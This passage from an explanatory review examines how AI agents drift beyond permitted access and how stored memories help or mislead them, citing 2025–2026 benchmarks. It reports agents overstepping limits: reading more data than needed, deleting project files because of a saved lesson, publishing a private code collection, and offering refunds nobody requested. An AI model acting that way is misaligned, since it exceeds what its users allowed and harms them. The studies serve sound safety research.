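| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5 | 23.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7 | 16.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9 | 2.9 | 25.1 |

The models that completed the most tasks also drifted the most. The drift was usually unnecessary, because on 86% of the tasks at least one run succeeded without any. Reading too much data was the most common kind of drift for nearly every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read too much data in 45% of runs and showed each of the other three kinds in 13 to 15%.

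A more elaborate harness, which makes a plan and then carries it out, reduced Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's drift from 61% to 8%. But among the runs without drift, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%, so the agent stayed within its limits largely by getting less done.

These rates are much higher than they would be in everyday use because the researchers kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs led to drift. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B made half of those runs, and the other trial model, Llama-3.3-70B, drifts far less, so the selection probably favoured tasks on which Qwen drifts. This may partly explain why Qwen has the highest rate. Some of the limits come from unwritten professional norms that people might disagree about. A person checked 20 of the tasks and found the permitted route workable in only 70% of them.

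Each task also took place in a single session, so the benchmark doesn't test approvals that an agent keeps from earlier work. But it does show that capable models often use access that is helpful but not necessary. An old permission is therefore unlikely to go unused just because the new task doesn't need it. This supports making permissions expire, at least those that could allow serious damage.

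For other permissions, asking again may cause more trouble than it prevents. The shop could give its nightly agent lasting access to the stock records, because an unnecessary look at them does little harm. Permission to order more kettles is riskier, since nobody is awake to stop a bad order. The owner could set a spending limit, have the permission end each month unless someone renews it, and hold each order until morning so that a person can cancel it.

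## Whether experience from past tasks helps or misleads

After a task, an agent can also save its full sequence of actions, a short lesson, or a skill, which is a procedure or piece of code it can reuse. When a similar task comes up, the harness retrieves the saved experience for the model to follow.

A saved procedure spares the agent from working everything out again. If the shop's agent needed twenty attempts to book a courier, a saved procedure might reduce the next booking to three steps. But the procedure may have worked because of conditions that nobody wrote down. The courier's form had certain fields, the parcel was already packed, and the manager had agreed to pay for next-day delivery. A trace of the earlier task shows which actions succeeded, but not which conditions they depended on.

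Researchers call it negative transfer when past experience makes an agent do worse than it would have without it. Experiments in 2026 found both large gains and severe negative transfer, sometimes in the same study.

### Agents imitate what they retrieve

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested one agent that answered questions about patient records, one that planned a car's path and one that identified attacks on computer networks. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this tendency experience following, and it explains much of the later evidence.

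Imitating an old output helps if it was right, but if it was wrong, the agent may copy the mistake and store the result, leaving two bad examples for the next similar task. The researchers started each agent with 100 or 180 examples and compared four rules for adding more.

| What the agent saved | Patient records (% correct) | Driving (% successful) | Network attacks (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
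| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Results that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Results that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing new, though only slightly for network attacks. Having a language model approve what was saved helped a lot with patient records, but the driving agent still did worse than with its original examples. The strictest rule worked best for all three agents, but it is also the hardest to apply outside a benchmark because somebody has to know the right answer.

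Some stored examples looked similar to the new task but gave the agent little guidance. Xiong and colleagues tracked how well the agent did each time it retrieved an example, and deleted examples with poor average results. When they scored the agent against known answers, this raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results instead, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because the judge's errors led to the deletion of good examples.

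An agent can learn the wrong lesson from an accurate record of success. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a customer-service agent whose memory linked refunds with high ratings, so it began offering refunds nobody had requested. In over 60% of the cases tested, leading models of that year, including GPT-5, chose actions that had succeeded before but harmed the interests of users or others. Saving only highly rated conversations would not have prevented the refund problem, because those conversations caused it.

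### Sharing experience between agents

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) designed *XferAgent* to get the benefit of experience with less of the risk. The system turns each finished task into a lesson about what worked or failed. Before sharing a lesson with other agents, it removes the original task, the final answer and the full sequence of actions. It then ranks each lesson by its similarity to the new task and by how earlier tasks turned out when an agent had that lesson in its context window.

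For a lesson that both the agent and its peers have used, the outcome score is

score = (z + κs) / (n + κ)

Here n is the number of times this agent has used the lesson, z is how many of those uses succeeded, s is the score from other agents, and κ sets how much weight s gets. With κ = 2, a lesson with s = 0.8 starts at a score of 0.8. If this agent uses it three times and succeeds once, the score falls to (1 + 1.6) / 5 = 0.52. As n grows, the agent's own results outweigh those of other agents. If no lesson is relevant enough, XferAgent adds nothing.

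The main test was GAIA, a set of questions that require multi-step reasoning and tools such as web search. The table shows accuracy on 301 questions.

| Memory | GPT-5.6 Luna (% correct) | Qwen3-Next-80B (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 27.6 |
| XferAgent | 52.2 | 29.6 |
| ExpGraph | 47.5 | 27.2 |
| AgentKB | 46.5 | 28.9 |
| ReasoningBank | 46.2 | 26.9 |
| Mem0 | 44.9 | 25.9 |
| LightMem | 41.9 | 21.6 |

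With GPT-5.6 Luna, XferAgent scored 3.99 percentage points above the no-memory baseline, while all five competing methods scored below it. With the Qwen model, AgentKB also scored above the baseline. Past outcomes seem to matter, because without them XferAgent's accuracy with Luna fell to 48.17%, the same as with no memory.

However, 3.99 points is only 12 questions, and chance could account for some of them. In another test, the researchers varied two settings that turned out not to affect which lessons the agent received. Accuracy on 45 questions still fell by 7 to 11 points, presumably because the agent's performance varies between runs. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so the equivalent on 301 questions would be about 2.6 to 4.3 points. XferAgent's lead is within that range, and ExpGraph's deficit of two questions, or about 0.7 points, is well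 below it. LightMem's deficit of 19 questions, or about 6.3 points, is above the range and so harder to attribute to chance.

Li and colleagues also let agents attempt 165 GAIA questions three times while their memories grew. The share solved at least once rose from 56.4% to 74.5%. An agent without memory solved 52.1%, but it had only one attempt, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the rise came from experience.

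### Whole tasks or parts of tasks

The shop may never again sell 100 kettles to that hotel, but its agent will often need to find a customer's invoice address. This suggests saving a skill for each part of a task instead of one for the whole. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Break It Down, Pass It On* with 11 models on three benchmarks covering everyday apps, office documents and data analysis. One agent worked through each task as a whole and saved one skill at the end. Another divided the task into subtasks and saved a skill after each. The table gives average success rates.

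| How the agent worked and saved skills | No skills (%) | Skills as text (%) | Skills as code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks | 22.1 | 20.9 | 18.0 |
| Subtasks | 24.8 | 26.7 | 25.3 |

Whole-task skills lowered average success and subtask skills raised it. To check that the skills caused the difference, the researchers gave the whole-task agent the other agent's subtask skills. It did better with these than with its own on all three benchmarks.

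The average effects were small, but some individual effects were very large. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, whole-task skills written as code reduced Gemini-3.1-Pro's success rate from 68.1% to 52.3% and that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from 27.3% to 1.0%. Subtask skills written as code raised Gemini's success rate from 68.3% to 77.5%. Whole-task skills also helped in some cases, such as when text versions raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 7.4% to 18.0%.

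Feng and colleagues explain the pattern with a score for each skill:

utility = specificity × abstractness

Specificity is the probability that the skill is at least as similar to its closest task as two randomly chosen tasks are to each other. Abstractness measures how evenly the skill's relevance is spread across all tasks, and is close to 1 when the skill is about equally relevant to every task. A note to "be careful" would be abstract but not specific, and a transcript of the hotel order would be the reverse. The product of the two properties predicted success, but neither did alone. The subtask agent's success rate rose from 22.8% on tasks where the retrieved skills had the lowest utility to 31.0% on tasks where they had the highest.

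A developer can calculate this score from the text of the skills and task descriptions, without running the agent. But the score measures only resemblance, so a courier procedure for a form that no longer exists could score as highly as one that works.

Experience can carry over between different kinds of programming. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents memories only from benchmarks other than the one they were working on. With GPT-5-mini, general insights raised the average score on six benchmarks from 52.3% to 56.0%. Full records of commands raised the average only to 53.4% and lowered the score on two of the six. The agents benefited mostly from working habits, such as inspecting the files first and testing the result, rather than from particular code. The largest gain on one benchmark, 8.3 points, was probably a single task, because all the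 scores on that benchmark are multiples of one twelfth.

### Old actions in a changed environment

Unlike general insights, full action sequences include details that can go out of date. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents did household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulation where they act by typing commands. Their memory held 252 successful runs, but these used an older command format.

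Qwen2.5-14B completed 72.4% of the 134 tasks with no retrieved runs, but only 20.1% with ten successful runs in the context window. The larger Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.3% to 69.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini fell from 78.4% to 59.7%.

The runs also averaged about 15,400 tokens per task, so their length might have caused the drop. The researchers tested this by changing one thing at a time. Cutting the old runs to about 2,000 tokens raised the smaller Qwen model's success only to 23.1%. Leaving them at full length but updating the commands in 19 of 877 lines raised it to 82.1%, so about 2% of the lines had made an otherwise useful memory very harmful.

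The researchers' method, MATE, makes such repairs after the memory system has retrieved the runs and before the model reads them:

1. It removes old instructions that might compete with the current ones.
2. It pairs each action with what the agent saw before and after it.
3. It replaces outdated commands using a fixed list, and leaves any command that isn't on the list unchanged.
4. It shortens the result to fit a set limit.

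The two Qwen models completed 81.3% and 93.3% of the tasks with MATE, which used about a tenth of the tokens of the original runs. A list of the corrected actions did nearly as well, at 79.1% and 91.8%, so most of the benefit came from correcting the commands. MATE wouldn't detect a change to the courier's form, so somebody would still have to notice that the commands had changed and write the list.

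Full runs helped when nothing in them was out of date. With newly collected ALFWorld runs, the smaller model completed 79.9% of tasks, slightly more than with MATE. In a travel-planning test, where decisions about hotels, meals and transport affect one another, the larger model produced acceptable plans 11.3% of the time with full runs, 6.4% with MATE and 0.3% with neither.

A procedure can also have the right format but the wrong goal. Instructions for heating tin until it melts share many words with a request to cool tin until it solidifies. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *STRATA* that an agent using its framework's built-in memory scored −100 on one group of simulated science tasks because of this kind of confusion. An agent without memory had no trouble with the same tasks.

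Zhu and colleagues' own system links procedures with opposite goals. When it retrieves one, it also shows the other and warns against confusing them. This raised its score on the science benchmark from 78.7 to 96.7, but the benchmark has only 23 tasks. The system also recognises only two pairs of opposites (heat/cool and create/delete), so it works when developers know which confusion to expect.

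### Lessons that reach too far

A lesson from an earlier task can lead an agent to do more than the user allowed. *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose memory contains an unverified statement that routine cleanup means clearing the entire workspace. The memory system turns this statement into a lesson. When the user later asks the agent to remove only temporary files and keep the project files, the agent follows the lesson and deletes files it should have kept.

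To confirm the cause, Chen and colleagues restart the task from the same point with the same files, tools and other memories, but replace the lesson's instruction with neutral text. This time the agent keeps the project files.

The statement in this example was wrong from the start, but a lesson from a sound decision could cause the same damage. Suppose the first workspace had contained only temporary files. Clearing it would have been correct, and "to clean up, clear the workspace" would have been a fair summary of what worked, but it omits the condition that nothing there was worth keeping. A permission that covered only temporary files would prevent the later deletion regardless of the lesson, which is a good reason not to rely on the memory system alone.

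Preferences can also spread too far less obviously, by changing how an agent sets up a tool for an unrelated task. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who likes to skim novels. When the agent later merges a large product catalogue, it sets the tool's validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive". The mistake is easy to miss because the agent has chosen the right tool.

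The researchers built 105 such scenarios and measured the share of important settings that changed for the worse compared with a run without memory. Across eight models, this share was 38 to 83% when the memory contained a misleading preference and 5 to 12% when it contained neutral facts about the user. These are worst-case figures, because a language model wrote each scenario and revised it over up to four attempts to cause as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2.

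Some of the effect came from shared words, as when a user's preference for economy flights matches a setting called "economy". When Dabas and colleagues swapped the memories between scenarios to remove the shared words, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. Existing memory systems often worsened the problem by storing the preference as a general instruction, without the personal context it came from.

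Real tools also have settings of this kind. An automated scan flagged 608 of 6,062 publicly listed tools as vulnerable. The researchers then tried to cause drift in 50 flagged tools and 50 unflagged ones, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one case, a preference for taking risks led the model to publish a private collection of health-related code.

### When an old method stops working

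A method can work for months and then fail because conditions have changed. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *TEPA* with tasks in which the correct tool for a type of file later changes. Before the change, a memory that kept everything did well. After the change, the success rate was 21.0% with that memory and 30.9% with no memory. TEPA, which withdraws methods that have started to fail, reached 95.0%.

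Zhou and colleagues also state when a memory that keeps everything does more harm than good:

ξ × η > b

Here ξ is the probability that the memory returns an outdated record, η is the probability that the agent follows it, and b is the benefit of the records that are still current. If the memory returns an outdated method half the time and the agent follows it in 80% of those cases, the loss is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the current records would have to raise success by more than 40 percentage points to make up for it. Models often follow outdated facts when nothing contradicts them, so η can be high.

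TEPA groups records by the kind of task they apply to and counts the results for and against each record. Once a record has at least three recent results, TEPA withdraws it if fewer than 34% of those results were successes. TEPA archives withdrawn records and can restore one if its method starts to work again.

A simpler memory replaced the old method only when the agent succeeded with a new one. After the change, this memory did no better than one that kept everything, because the agent kept using the old tool and rarely found a replacement. An agent that saves only its successes can miss the evidence that its method no longer works.

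These effects may differ in size for real agents, because a fixed program made the choices in these tests. A language model might read the error message and try another tool. In a separate test with changing user preferences, the best version of TEPA succeeded 91.0% of the time overall, statistically the same as an agent with no memory. TEPA avoided the harm of outdated preferences, but remembering preferences gave the agent no overall benefit.

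### When a task cannot be done without memory

The tasks discussed so far could be done without memory. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested tasks that required it, such as paying a refund that the customer and the agent had agreed on in an earlier session. A program checked that the amount was not available anywhere else. In the first experiments, agents completed none of these tasks without memory and 55 to 100% of the simplest ones with it. These results show how much memory can help when it holds the only copy of a fact, but they don't measure how much it helps in an average job.

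Memory design mattered more when the fact had changed between sessions. The table covers three models in customer support, computer operations and personal assistance.

| Memory | Tasks completed after a fact had changed (range across models and areas, %) |
|---|---|
| Search over past sessions | 30–95 |
| Facts that the system overwrites when they change | 70–100 |
| Summary that a language model rewrites after each session | 80–100 |
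| Full transcript of every session | 100 |

Search returned the old and new values together, and the model had to choose between them. When the correct value was in the search results, GPT-4.1-mini acted on it in only 30 of 55 cases, a failure rate of 45%. The true failure rate may be somewhat lower because the program that searched the agent's tool calls for the exact value missed some uses. A person who reviewed 100 cases found seven such misses.

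Mishra and Mishra found that adding stale records at a rate of 30% lowered success by 25 percentage points for a memory that combined search with stored facts. Success fell by 20 points for stored facts alone, but that result was less certain. The combined memory also did worse than stored facts alone when facts had changed, because its search returned old values that the stored facts had already replaced.

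Not acting on a memory is sometimes reasonable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 completed 75% of one set of refund tasks when given the full transcript. When it failed, it quoted the right amount but asked for a supervisor's approval instead of paying, because the only evidence for the amount was what the customer had said. This counts as a failure on the benchmark, but many shops would prefer it.

Reading the full transcript was the most accurate option in these tests of changed facts, but not when a task required several facts at once. It also cost 2.7 times as much as using no memory in one set of tasks. At these prices, that was only about a tenth of a cent per session, so reliability probably matters more than cost until the history becomes very long.

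### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from whether the agent could get the information without memory. An agent can't work out by reasoning that a refund was agreed last week, so almost any memory that works helps. It can find the answer to a GAIA question by searching, so a lesson from an earlier task can only make the search faster or more reliable. A slightly wrong lesson takes up attention and may mislead a capable model.

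Whether experience helps also depends on whether the environment has changed since the agent saved it. The ALFWorld study is the clearest evidence, because the same kind of memory caused a loss of 52 points with old commands and a gain of 7.5 with current ones. Benchmarks that collect and reuse experience in an unchanging simulation will therefore tend to overstate how well memory would work in a business that updates its tools.

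The effect of the model is less consistent. *LifeMem* (2026) found that weaker models gained more from experience, perhaps because they have more to learn. Experience may also harm weaker models more, since outdated commands hurt the smaller Qwen model far more than the larger one. But strong models also seem to benefit when the experience is in a suitable form. Gemini-3.1-Pro, the strongest model in the study of skills, gained more than nine points on AppWorld from subtask skills written as code.

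Researchers disagree about whether memories get worse as they grow. *LifeMem* reports more negative transfer as unstructured memories fill up. Zhu and colleagues found that a store of 269 procedures gave worse results than one limited to 201, but Kim and colleagues found that a larger collection helped their coding agents. These findings can be compatible, because a larger collection is more likely to include a good match but also a misleading one. The result then depends on how well the system selects records and whether it can return nothing when none fits, as XferAgent and STRATA can. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) warns that missing or poorly matched examples can make agents worse at new tasks.

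Comparing memory systems only with one another can hide these failures. On GAIA with GPT-5.6 Luna, accuracy was almost six points higher with ExpGraph than with LightMem, but slightly higher still with no memory at all. A developer who compared only the two systems might have concluded that memory was working well. The shop should therefore compare an agent that uses its courier procedure with one that has never seen it, and repeat the test when the courier changes its form.
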